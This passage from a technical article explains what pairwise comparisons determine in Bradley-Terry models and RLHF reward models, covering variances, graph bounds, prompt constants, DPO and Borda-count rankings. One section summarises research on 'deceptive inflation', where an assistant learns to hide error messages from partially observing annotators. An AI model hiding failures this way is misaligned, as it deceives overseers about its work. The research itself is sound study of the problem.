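| b | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| c | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Every row of the matrix sums to zero because the data carry no information about a shift of all the scores, so the matrix has no ordinary inverse. Its pseudoinverse is a substitute that ignores the shift. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show that with many comparisons the pseudoinverse gives the variances of scores that sum to zero. They recommend the sum-to-zero convention because it minimizes the total variance of the scores. In the chain that total is 1.78, compared with 4 if a's score is fixed at zero. The variance of a difference between two scores is the same under either convention.

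*Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) explains these variances by analogy with an electrical network. Each edge becomes a resistor whose resistance is one divided by the edge's weight. The large-sample variance of the difference between two fitted scores is then the effective resistance between the two items. In the chain, each edge has a resistance of 1/0.75 = 1.33. Resistances in series add up, so the variance of r_a − r_c is 2.67 and its standard error is 1.63.

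The prediction that a beats c 90% of the time is therefore very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for r_a − r_c runs from −1.00 to 5.40, which corresponds to win rates from 27% to 99.5%. The normal approximation behind this interval is crude for such a small sample. With the same observed win rates but 400 comparisons per pair instead of four, the interval for a's win rate against c would run from 87% to 93%.

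Adding a parallel path of comparisons between two items lowers the variance of their estimated score difference, just as adding a parallel path in a circuit lowers the resistance. If people also compared a with c four times and the true win rate was 90%, the variance would fall from 2.67 to 1.36. For a fixed number of comparisons, going through an intermediate item can give a lower variance than comparing two items directly. Suppose a beats c 99% of the time and b's score is exactly halfway between theirs. One hundred direct comparisons of a and c give a variance of 1.01, while fifty of a with b and fifty of b with c give 0.48.

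### Error bounds and the choice of pairs

Shah and colleagues proved how the error of the maximum likelihood fit depends on the graph, for n items, N comparisons and scores between −B and B. They showed that the squared error in score differences, averaged over the comparisons people made, is of order n/N for every connected graph, and that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

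The graph affects the error for pairs that people did not compare, and therefore the total error in the scores. The sum of the squared errors of all n scores is at most a constant times n/(λ₂N), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons. λ₂ is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if only a few edges connect large parts of it. It cannot exceed 2/(n − 1), and in the worst case no choice of pairs or estimation method achieves a total squared error below order n²/N.

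The table compares four ways to distribute 9,900 comparisons among 100 equally good items. The standard errors follow from the resistance rule, and the last column gives the worst-case total error from Shah and colleagues.

| Comparison graph | Comparisons per joined pair | Largest standard error of a difference | Order of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every pair | 2 | 0.20 | n²/N |
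| Star: one item against all the others | 100 | 0.28 | n²/N |
| Barbell: two complete halves joined by one edge | about 4 | 1.03 | between n³/N and n⁴/N |
| Path: each item against the next | 100 | 1.99 | between n³/N and n⁴/N |

All four graphs are connected, so each identifies every difference in scores. But the error between the two ends of the path is ten times as large as any error in the complete graph. In the barbell, all the information about how one half compares with the other comes from about four comparisons. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, errors were likewise lowest for the complete graph and the star and highest for the barbell and the path. Shah and colleagues also show that a sparse graph can match the complete one if it has no bottleneck like the barbell's.

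Later work has tightened these bounds. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that once each joined pair has enough comparisons, the best achievable relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the errors in all score differences at once, with one term for the effective resistance between the two items and another that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. The theorem assumes that the second-smallest eigenvalue, this time with each edge weighted by its number of comparisons, is much larger than (ln n)². For 100 items, (ln n)² is about 21. The eigenvalue is 200 for the complete graph in the table but about 0.1 for the path, so the theorem does not cover the path.

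The constants in the bounds of Shah and colleagues also grow quickly with B, the limit on the scores. Bong and Rinaldo showed that these bounds are too pessimistic when people mostly compare items of similar quality, because the error depends on the score gaps between compared items. A leaderboard can therefore span a wide range of scores without large errors if each item is compared with enough of its neighbours. Chen found that on a line of n items, comparing each item with those up to about √n places away in each direction (about 100 places for 10,000 items) makes distant items nearly as easy to compare as adjacent ones.

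## What comparisons determine about a language model's reward function

The results for a fixed list of items assume that people compare the same items many times. In reward modelling, an item is a prompt plus one answer, and most items appear in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues describe a typical dataset as N items with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the items are language models, and each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

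Ten thousand prompts, each with two answers compared once, give a comparison graph of 10,000 unconnected edges. If every answer had its own free score, these data would determine almost nothing. Scores could not be compared across prompts, and the fitted gap between the two answers to each prompt would be infinite because each pair has only one result. Training works because the reward model computes rewards from features of the text, so a comparison on one prompt also changes the rewards on other prompts.

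Sun and colleagues proved that, for a neural network on fixed features, the fitted reward differences converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the BTL model holds, the true reward is smooth, and people rarely compare answers of very different quality. But the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. For a moderately smooth reward on 4,096 features, doubling the number of comparisons lowers the main term of their bound by only about 0.1%. Reward models learn much faster in practice, presumably because real rewards have a simpler structure than the theorem allows for.

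### A free constant for every prompt

If both answers in every comparison respond to the same prompt x, the data depend only on the differences r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone leaves these differences unchanged, so a reward function has a free constant for every prompt, whereas the scores of a connected list of items have only one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an f(x).

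Suppose a reward model gives 3.1 to an answer about tax law and 1.4 to a poem. Another reward function could add 7 to the reward of every answer to the poem's prompt, which would give the poem 8.4. Both functions predict the same probability for every comparison between answers to the same prompt, so such comparisons can't determine whether the tax answer or the poem is better. How high the reward model scores one prompt's answers relative to another's depends on how it generalises between prompts.

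Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects shifted the rewards to average zero on each prompt. Like the penalty for separate groups of items, this convention treats the sampled answers to every prompt as equally good on average. The constant added to each prompt's rewards matters if a developer discards all answers below some fixed reward, or keeps the top tenth of answers across all prompts.

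### Features that never vary within a pair

The reward is easiest to analyse when it is a weighted sum of fixed features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights. A comparison then depends only on θ·z, where z is the difference between the two answers' features.

Suppose the two features are an answer's accuracy, from 0 to 1, and whether it includes a safety warning. The language model that wrote the answers adds a warning to every answer about medicine and to no others, so the two answers in a pair either both include a warning or both omit one. The difference between their feature vectors therefore always has the form (z₁, 0). With unlimited data, the comparisons determine the weight on accuracy, say 2, but any weight w on warnings fits equally well.

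A new language model writes two answers to one medical question. One has accuracy 0.9 and no warning, so its reward is 1.8. The other has accuracy 0.6 and a warning, so its reward is 1.2 + w. The second answer ranks higher if w is above 0.6, but the data do not determine whether it is. A penalty on large weights would set w to zero and rank the first answer higher, but no annotator expressed that preference.

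Two features can also vary together. If the longer answer is always proportionally more accurate, every difference is a multiple of (1, 1). The comparisons then determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit equally well, although the last rewards only length.

In general, comparisons identify θ·v for every vector v that is a weighted sum of observed differences, because θ·v is then the same weighted sum of log-odds. They identify nothing else about θ, because adding a vector perpendicular to every observed difference leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, they can't identify the prompt constants, because a feature of the prompt alone never varies within a pair. If every item has its own indicator feature, the comparisons identify θ up to a common shift exactly when the graph is connected.

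### Why a policy can fail although the fit converges

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded the error of the maximum likelihood fit for linear rewards that follow the BTL model. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the n observed comparisons, d the number of features and λ any small positive number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ and the true weights θ* satisfy

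√[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)] ≤ C √[(d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

Here C is a constant, B limits the length of the weight vector, and L limits the length of the feature vectors. The factor γ is 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), which equals p(1 − p) for two answers whose rewards differ by LB. It falls from 0.197 to 0.0066 as LB rises from 1 to 5, so the bound becomes about 30 times looser.

When λ is negligible, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward differences, θ̂·z, over the training pairs. The bound therefore guarantees that the fit becomes accurate on differences like those in the data as comparisons are added, and quadrupling their number halves the bound. It doesn't limit the error in the weight on warnings in the example, because that error doesn't affect the left side.

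A policy trained on the fitted reward can exploit such gaps. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers in which the policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. In a simpler example, a beats b 75% of the time and c beats b 25% of the time. People compare a with b thousands of times but compare c with b only once. If c wins that comparison, which has a one in four chance of happening, the fit raises c's reward as far as the limits allow and the policy picks c, which has 2.2 points less true reward than a. Averaged over both outcomes of that comparison, the loss is 0.55 points, and more comparisons of a with b would not reduce it.

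As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic policy, which rates each answer by the lowest reward, relative to some reference, that is still plausible given the data. With b as the reference, a's rating is close to its true lead of 1.1, while c's rating is low because one comparison leaves its reward uncertain. In the four-answer problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

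The reference is necessary because the data may determine the difference between two answers' rewards without determining either reward on its own. If the answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first feature never varies, so the uncertainty about each answer's reward grows without bound as λ goes to zero, while the uncertainty about their difference stays small. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

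Pessimism's guarantee weakens as the data cover the best answers less well, and pessimism may reject an excellent answer because nobody compared anything like it. Developers also cannot compute the pessimistic policy directly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a rationale for InstructGPT's penalty on moving away from the starting model. That penalty only loosely matches pessimism, because it depends on what the starting model tends to write and not on which features the comparisons covered. The two roughly agree when the compared answers come from the starting model.

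Developers can also improve the coverage by choosing which pairs to send to annotators. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) choose the pairs before collecting any labels, so that the feature differences cover the directions that matter. Two excellent answers with nearly the same features are a poor pair to compare under this criterion. For linear rewards, the method's worst-case loss is within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

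### What each use of the reward needs

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether an ambiguity matters. The test groups together reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for an application if, within each group, all the functions would lead to the same result.

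Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward function orders the answers to one prompt. Its choice therefore stays the same if we add a constant to all the rewards for that prompt, or transform them in any other way that preserves their order.

Reinforcement learning with a Kullback-Leibler penalty needs more. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y and π(y) the trained model's. Training maximises

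Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Now define π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. Adding a constant f(x) to every reward for the prompt multiplies both e^(r(y)/β) and Z by e^(f(x)/β). This factor cancels in π*, so the constant does not affect the optimal policy either.

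The scale of the reward affects the trained policy, because the policy depends on r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and it squares the factor by which training multiplies the odds between two answers. A developer can compensate by tuning β, but only if annotators are equally noisy on every prompt. Suppose two prompts have the same gap in quality between their answers, but annotators are twice as noisy on the second, so they choose the better answer 75% of the time on the first prompt and 63% on the second. The fitted reward gaps are 1.099 and 0.549. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 9 on the first prompt and by 3 on the second.

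Direct preference optimisation solves the same formula for the reward. Since β ln Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels from the reward difference, and the BTL loss becomes a function of the language model's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). Each class contains only one such reward because the probabilities must sum to 1.

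If the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, β is 1, and the starting model gives each answer a probability of one half, then ln Z is 0.878. Subtracting it leaves rewards of 0.322 and −0.478, which correspond to probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same result. Direct preference optimisation therefore fixes the prompt constant by convention, and the constant doesn't show which prompt has the better answers.

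The size of the gaps between rewards also matters when a system can't control the outcome of its action. Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank paper gives the example of a choice between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the good outcome has reward 1 and the catastrophe has reward 0. If the risky action succeeds 90% of the time, the safe action is better only if the mediocre outcome is worth more than 0.9, which can't be determined from the order of the three outcomes alone.

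### Order consistency and comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues argue that most uses of a reward model need only the order of the rewards, and conclude that the BTL model is one choice among several. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two prompt-answer pairs in the same order as the true reward. If annotators are more reliable when the gap in true reward is larger, a model that agrees with nearly all their choices will also agree with nearly all of the true order.

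One alternative to BTL is an ordinary classifier. It takes one prompt and answer at a time and predicts whether that answer won its comparison. The predicted log-odds serve as the reward. Because the model doesn't have to score both answers in a pair together, developers can use standard tools such as decision trees.

If only order matters, the two answers in a comparison also don't need to share a prompt. Sun and colleagues proved that annotators make fewer mistakes on average with answers to two randomly chosen prompts than with answers to the same prompt, if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape. Differences between prompts add to differences between answers, so the reward gaps are larger. For example, if rewards within each prompt are normal with variance 1 and annotators follow the BTL formula, they choose the better answer 72.5%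 of the time on pairs from the same prompt. If the prompt averages are also normal with variance 1, they choose correctly 77.8% of the time on pairs from different prompts.

The team tested both ideas in more than 12,000 runs. They used three open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B), each with and without extra fine-tuning, and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Instead of using human annotators, they treated an existing "golden" reward model's scores as the truth and simulated annotators with error rates from 5% to 38%. After training each reward model on 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, they used it to pick the best of 500 answers and measured how much the golden score improved.

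The classifiers generally did better than the BTL model, and their lead grew as the labels became noisier, but BTL did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Cross-prompt comparisons gave better reward models than same-prompt ones. To find out why, the researchers generated ten answers to each prompt and compared either the two middle-ranked answers or the best and the worst. Training on same-prompt comparisons of the middle-ranked answers often produced a reward model that was no help, and comparing across prompts improved it greatly. Comparing across prompts made little difference when the pair was the best and worst answers. Randomly sampled pairs differed about as much as the middle-ranked pairs, so the researchers expect cross-prompt comparisons to help on ordinary datasets too.

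The evidence for cross-prompt comparisons is weaker than these results suggest. The golden model puts every answer to every prompt on a single scale, but people may have no stable opinion on whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law. If the golden model was trained on comparisons within prompts, as most reward models are, its prompt constants come from generalisation rather than human judgment. With real annotators, cross-prompt comparisons would determine the prompt constants, but those constants might measure how easy or pleasant a prompt is.

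### Predicting comparisons and recovering the reward

A reward model can predict new comparisons well even if its weights are wrong. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats predicting comparisons and recovering the weights as separate goals. It studies weighted sums of features in which the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

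Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.4, and in every compared pair one answer is better on both features. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also predict all these comparisons correctly. But if one answer scores 0.2 higher than another on the first feature and 0.5 lower on the second, its reward is 0.08 lower under the true weights and 0.13 higher under the other weights.

Without noise, the number of comparisons needed for good predictions grows only in proportion to the number of features, whichever pairs people see, but recovering the weights can still be infeasible. Noise can help identify the weights. If an answer leads by 1 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second, the BTL model predicts a win rate of 69.0% under the true weights and 72.1% under the alternative weights, so repeating the comparison enough times would distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues could bound the error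 in the weights because they assumed BTL noise, and the bound covers every weight if the data vary in every direction.

Noise makes prediction harder. Ge and colleagues proved that under BTL or Thurstone noise, no method can efficiently learn to predict the true order for every possible distribution of pairs. The difficulty comes from nearly tied pairs, where each label is close to a coin flip. A mistake on such a pair loses almost no reward, but their measure counts it as much as any other mistake, so the result is less serious than it sounds. They also show that prediction is efficient again if the feature vectors are well spread out and the noise is not too severe near ties. If the learner can choose the pairs, it can recover the weights efficiently with or without noise.

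Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which tests prediction on pairs like those in the training data. Reinforcement learning then changes what the language model writes. Two reward functions that agree on the old answers may rank the new ones differently, so high held-out accuracy is weaker evidence that the reward model ranks the new answers correctly than that it ranks the old ones correctly. Order consistency likewise helps only if it holds for the answers that the trained language model will produce.

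### Tasks with many steps

A coding agent may read a bug report, edit a file and run the tests before anyone judges the result. Annotators then compare whole runs, and the BTL score of a run is its return, the sum of the rewards for its steps. Researchers often multiply each later reward by a further factor γ below 1, called the discount rate. Unlimited comparisons would determine the return of every possible run up to one constant, but not how the return divides among the steps.

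Suppose one reward function gives the three steps of a successful run 0, 0 and 10 points, and another gives them 3, 3 and 4. A second run stops after the first step. The first function gives it 0 for that step and 0 for stopping, and the other gives it 3 and then −3. Under both functions the successful run totals 10 and the stopped run totals 0, so annotators comparing whole runs would give the same answers whichever function they used.

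This is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s, with zero for final states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, γ is 1 and Φ is 0 at the start, 3 after reading the report and 6 after the edit. When we sum the added terms over a run, the intermediate values cancel and only −Φ(start) remains. If the starting state is a prompt, this is a prompt constant.

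Potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so the ambiguity is harmless for training. *From r to Q* (2024) applies the same idea to text generation, where each new token is a step. Direct preference optimisation can learn the optimal policy for any reward on individual tokens, as long as the compared answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. But many different token rewards lead to that policy, so we cannot tell which words the annotators liked from token rewards computed from the trained model.

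In one respect, comparisons reveal more about a reward function than is needed to find the optimal policy. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. One reward function gives 10 for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 5 in both cases. The action is worth 5 on average under either function, so an expert's behaviour would not distinguish them. Comparisons of finished runs would, because only the first function gives a successful run a higher reward than a failed one. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for changes like this, which alter the rewards for individual outcomes but keep their average the same. The difference matters if the chance of success changes. At 90%, the action is worth 9 under the first function and still 5 under the second.

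### When annotators see only part of what happened

These results assume that annotators know everything that affects the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies annotators who see only part of a run, form a belief about the rest, and compare runs by their expected return under that belief. If each run always produces the same observations, a standard fit with unlimited data recovers how good each run looks to the annotator.

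Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 and a failed one 0. The annotator values a failure with a visible error at 0. If the log shows no error, the annotator thinks there is a 75% chance of success and values the run at 3. Under the BTL model, the annotator will then prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 95% of the time. Both runs are equally bad, but reinforcement learning would teach the assistant to hide errors. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of the misleading value of 3 more precise.

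Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the assistant makes the actual result worse in order to make its good work look good, for example by cluttering the output with verbose logs. They proved that any policy that maximises apparent return but is not truly optimal must show at least one of these problems relative to the optimal policy.

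If the annotator's belief is known exactly, one can try to correct for it, because the comparisons then give equations for the true returns. In the example, the clean log gives 0.75 × (value of success) + 0.25 × (value of hidden failure) = 3, with a visible failure fixed at 0. Values of 4 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 5 and −3, or 3 and 3. The last pair implies that hiding an error is as good as fixing it. If some successful runs showed proof of success, the annotators' choices would determine the value of success, and therefore the value of hidden failure. Lang and colleagues show that such corrections sometimes identify the returns fully and sometimes leave enough ambiguity to permit arbitrarily bad policies. In practice, developers would also have to estimate the annotators' beliefs, which is hard.

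### What anonymous comparisons hide about a population

Preference datasets often combine single comparisons from many annotators without recording who made which choice. With unlimited data of this kind, we would know what share of the population prefers each answer in each pair, but not which combinations of preferences individual people hold.

Consider two populations, each divided into equal halves:

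| Population | First half's ranking | Second half's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | c, b, a |
| 2 | b, a, c | c, a, b |

In both populations, every pair splits 50:50, so the BTL fit gives all three answers the same score. But everyone in population 1 ranks b in the middle, while everyone in population 2 ranks a there. A developer looking for a compromise that is nobody's last choice should pick b for population 1 and a for population 2, and the comparisons are not enough to tell which population they came from. The same problem occurs if people choose with BTL noise. If half the population has scores r and the other half has −r, every pair still splits 50:50, because σ(d) and σ(−d) average to one half for any score difference d.

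A second comparison from each annotator would distinguish the two populations, because the annotators who prefer a to b all prefer b to c in population 1, while none of them do in population 2. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons from each user are needed to rank language models by their average value to users. It notes that a platform with many comparisons may still struggle to get several from the same user.

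*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences cannot identify the distribution of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. This is true if the types can be anything, but it can fail under strong assumptions. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) considers two groups that each follow their own BTL model exactly. With n items, there are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 scores for each group and the share of one group. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, so four items give fewer probabilities than unknowns (6 against 7), and five items give more (10 against 9).

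Fang and colleagues report that with five or more items, and data on every pair, the two groups are generically identifiable. "Generically" means that exceptions, such as two groups with opposite scores and equal shares, make up a vanishingly small part of the possibilities. The result helps little in ordinary reward modelling, because annotators usually compare only two answers to each prompt.

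## What the fitted scores measure when people disagree

When annotators have different tastes, their pooled choices usually break the BTL model's product rule, as in the earlier example of a population split 60% to 40%. The maximum likelihood fit still gives every item a score, but there are no true BTL scores for it to estimate. We can work out what the fitted scores measure instead from a set of equations that hold at the minimum of the loss, whether or not the model is true.

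### Actual wins equal expected wins

Let w_ab be the number of times item a beat item b, and n_ab the number of times people compared the two. The part of the loss that involves a is

−Σ_b [w_ab ln σ(r_a − r_b) + w_ba ln σ(r_b − r_a)].

The derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so raising r_a changes the loss at the rate

−Σ_b [w_ab (1 − σ(r_a − r_b)) − w_ba σ(r_a − r_b)] = Σ_b n_ab σ(r_a − r_b) − Σ_b w_ab.

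At the minimum, this rate is zero for every item:

Σ_b w_ab = Σ_b n_ab σ(r_a − r_b).

The left side is the number of comparisons a won. The right side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, given how often a was compared with each opponent.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this the retrodictive criterion because the model has to reproduce the past win totals. They also cite proofs from the 1980s that the BTL table has the highest entropy of all tables of win probabilities that meet the criterion. Roughly, this means that it assumes the least beyond the win totals.

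The fitted scores depend only on how often people compared each pair and how many times each item won in total. Two datasets that match on both counts therefore give the same scores, even if different items won the individual comparisons.

### Why the fit ranks items by Borda count

The Borda count ranks items by the total number of pairwise votes each wins against the others. With three items, this is the same as giving two points to each voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the third.

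Suppose people compare every pair n times and every item has its own free score. Write W_a for a's total wins. The optimum equation becomes

W_a = n Σ_(b≠a) σ(r_a − r_b).

The sum leaves out a itself, so it runs over a different set of opponents for each item. Adding n/2 to both sides fixes this, because σ(r_a − r_a) is one half:

W_a + n/2 = n F(r_a), where F(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r_b) and the sum now includes every item.

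The function F is the same for all items and is strictly increasing because each of its terms is. An item with more wins therefore has a higher score, and items with equal wins have equal scores, so ranking the items by score gives the Borda order.

A quadratic penalty with weight α adds αr_a to the right side. Because nF(t) + αt is also strictly increasing, the order stays the same. With the penalty, the result also covers cases where one item wins every comparison.

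The proof holds even if nobody's choices follow the BTL formula. It does depend on the logistic curve, because under Thurstone's normal noise the win totals alone no longer determine the scores.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the optimum equation to Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), and credit a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues with the closest early statement of the ranking result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the equivalence for RLHF, with the penalty, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Researchers now often cite it in a single line, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) does, but it needs both conditions. Items no longer have free scores if the reward depends on features, and the ranking can also change if people compare some pairs more often than others.

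### Five voters

Suppose three voters rank three answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Each voter compares every pair once. Answer a wins 3 + 3 = 6 votes, b wins 2 + 5 = 7, and c wins 2 + 0 = 2. Setting c's score to zero, the optimum equations for a and b are

5σ(r_a − r_b) + 5σ(r_a) = 6 and 5σ(r_b − r_a) + 5σ(r_b) = 7.

The solution is about r_a = 1.24 and r_b = 1.55.

| Comparison | Votes | Actual share | Share under the fit |
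|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3:2 | 60% | 42.4% |
| a over c | 3:2 | 60% | 77.6% |
| b over c | 5:0 | 100% | 82.4% |

The fit puts b first, although 60% of the voters prefer a to b and 60% prefer a to c. All three fitted shares differ from the voters' actual shares, but the errors cancel when each option's wins are totaled. The expected wins for a are 5 × (0.424 + 0.776) = 6, which equals its actual number of wins.

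If a and b were tied at ln 4, or 1.386, each would have an 80% chance of beating c and an expected total of 6.5 votes, with 2.5 against the other and 4 against c. Since b actually won 7 and a won 6, raising b's score and lowering a's reduces the loss. The fit puts b ahead, even though a won more of the votes between them, because b's perfect record against c outweighs those votes.

The fit would be exactly the same for a population in which most people prefer b to a. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, a, c, and one ranks c, b, a. Then b beats a by 3 votes to 2, and a and b each beat c by 4 to 1. The majority's favourite is now b instead of a, but the win totals are again 6, 7 and 2, so the scores are again 1.24, 1.55 and 0.

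Choosing b in the first population can also be defended, because nobody ranks b last, while two of the five voters rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrower majority supports strongly. They also report the standard criticism that Borda can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

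Reinforcement learning magnifies the score gap of 0.305 between b and a. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of b over a by about 21 at the exact optimum.

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that the ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents an item beats by majority. In the first population, a beats two opponents, b beats one and c beats none, so a comes first. This changes the winner, even though discarding the minority labels looks like removing noise.

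### The same opinions, different comparisons

Now keep the first population's opinions, but have people compare a and b ten times as often as the other pairs. The record for a against b becomes 30:20, while the others stay at 3:2 and 5:0. The equations are now

50σ(r_a − r_b) + 5σ(r_a) = 33 and 50σ(r_b − r_a) + 5σ(r_b) = 25.

The solution is about r_a = 1.55 and r_b = 1.24, so a comes first. Nobody has changed their mind.

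The ranking of a and b switches when people compare them exactly twice as often as the other pairs. At that point a beats b 6 to 4, each has 9 wins in total, and equal scores of ln 4 match both totals. At any higher multiple, a scores higher than b.

Leaving out a pair can also decide the winner. If nobody compares a with c, the fit puts a above b by ln(3/2), and b's lead over c grows without limit, so a ranks first. If nobody compares a with b instead, the fit puts a above c by ln(3/2), but b's lead over c still grows without limit, so b ranks first.

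The fitted scores also give more weight to annotators who label more pairs. Suppose the two voters who put b first each label twice as many pairs as each of the other three. Then a beats b in only 3 of every 7 comparisons, and b comes first even if people compare a and b ten times as often as the other pairs.

With unlimited data, let p_ab be the share of the population's choices that favour a over b, and q_ab the share of all comparisons that people make between a and b. The fit converges to the scores that minimise

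−Σ q_ab [p_ab ln σ(r_a − r_b) + (1 − p_ab) ln σ(r_b − r_a)],

where the sum runs over pairs. Up to a constant, this is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones, weighted by how often people compare each pair.

If the BTL model is true, the true scores make every divergence zero, so they minimize the loss whatever the weights are. The choice of pairs then affects only the precision of the fit, provided the comparison graph is connected. If the model is false, no scores make every divergence zero, and the weights determine which pairs the model fits closely. In the example, the true probability that a beats b is 60%, but the model gives 42% with equal weights and 58% with the tenfold weight. More data would not correct these errors, because the figures already assume unlimited data.

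The unequal case still has a Borda interpretation if both answers in a comparison are drawn independently from one distribution. Halpern and colleagues show that the fit then ranks each answer by its chance of beating an opponent drawn from that distribution, counting a match against itself as half a win. In the example, the tenfold weight would arise if a and b each made up 10/21 of the draws and c made up 1/21. The weighted counts are then 0.552 for a, 0.476 for b and 0.214 for c. If all three were drawn equally often, the counts would be 0.567, 0.633 and 0.300. Answer b always beats c, but this helps b less when c is rare.

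In reward modelling, the answers being compared usually come from a language model, so the answers it generates most often are also the most frequent opponents. If developers sample answers from a different language model, two answers can swap places in the fitted ranking even though nobody's opinion of them has changed.

Leaderboards can have the same problem. The BTL ranking of chatbots matches the Borda ranking if every pair has the same number of votes, but otherwise the two can differ. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number of votes per pair on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, at tens to hundreds.

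### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity, random errors of judgment, facts that only the annotator can see, and the instructions the annotator was following. The reward model has to combine choices made in different contexts into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so by Borda count if people compare random pairs and the scores are unconstrained.

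Ranking answers by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average utility over all the contexts if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, and if the difference between two answers' noise can be small. An answer with a higher average utility then beats every opponent more often than an answer with a lower one does, so its Borda count is also higher.

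Ranking answers by fitted score and by average utility can give different orders when some people care much more than others. In an invented example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For a minority, that information determines whether they can afford to go. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, although including it has the higher average utility.

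This can happen even when the majority is right about what is best on average, as a second example shows. Suppose 60% of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer b is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values answer c at 2. The people who value b at 1 all value a at 0.

| Answer | Average utility | Average share of votes against the other two |
|---|---|---|
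| a | 6.0 | 60% |
| b | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2.0 | 25% |

Here 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c and 90% prefer b to c, so the majority agrees with the average utility on every pair. The BTL fit still ranks b first, with scores of about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c.

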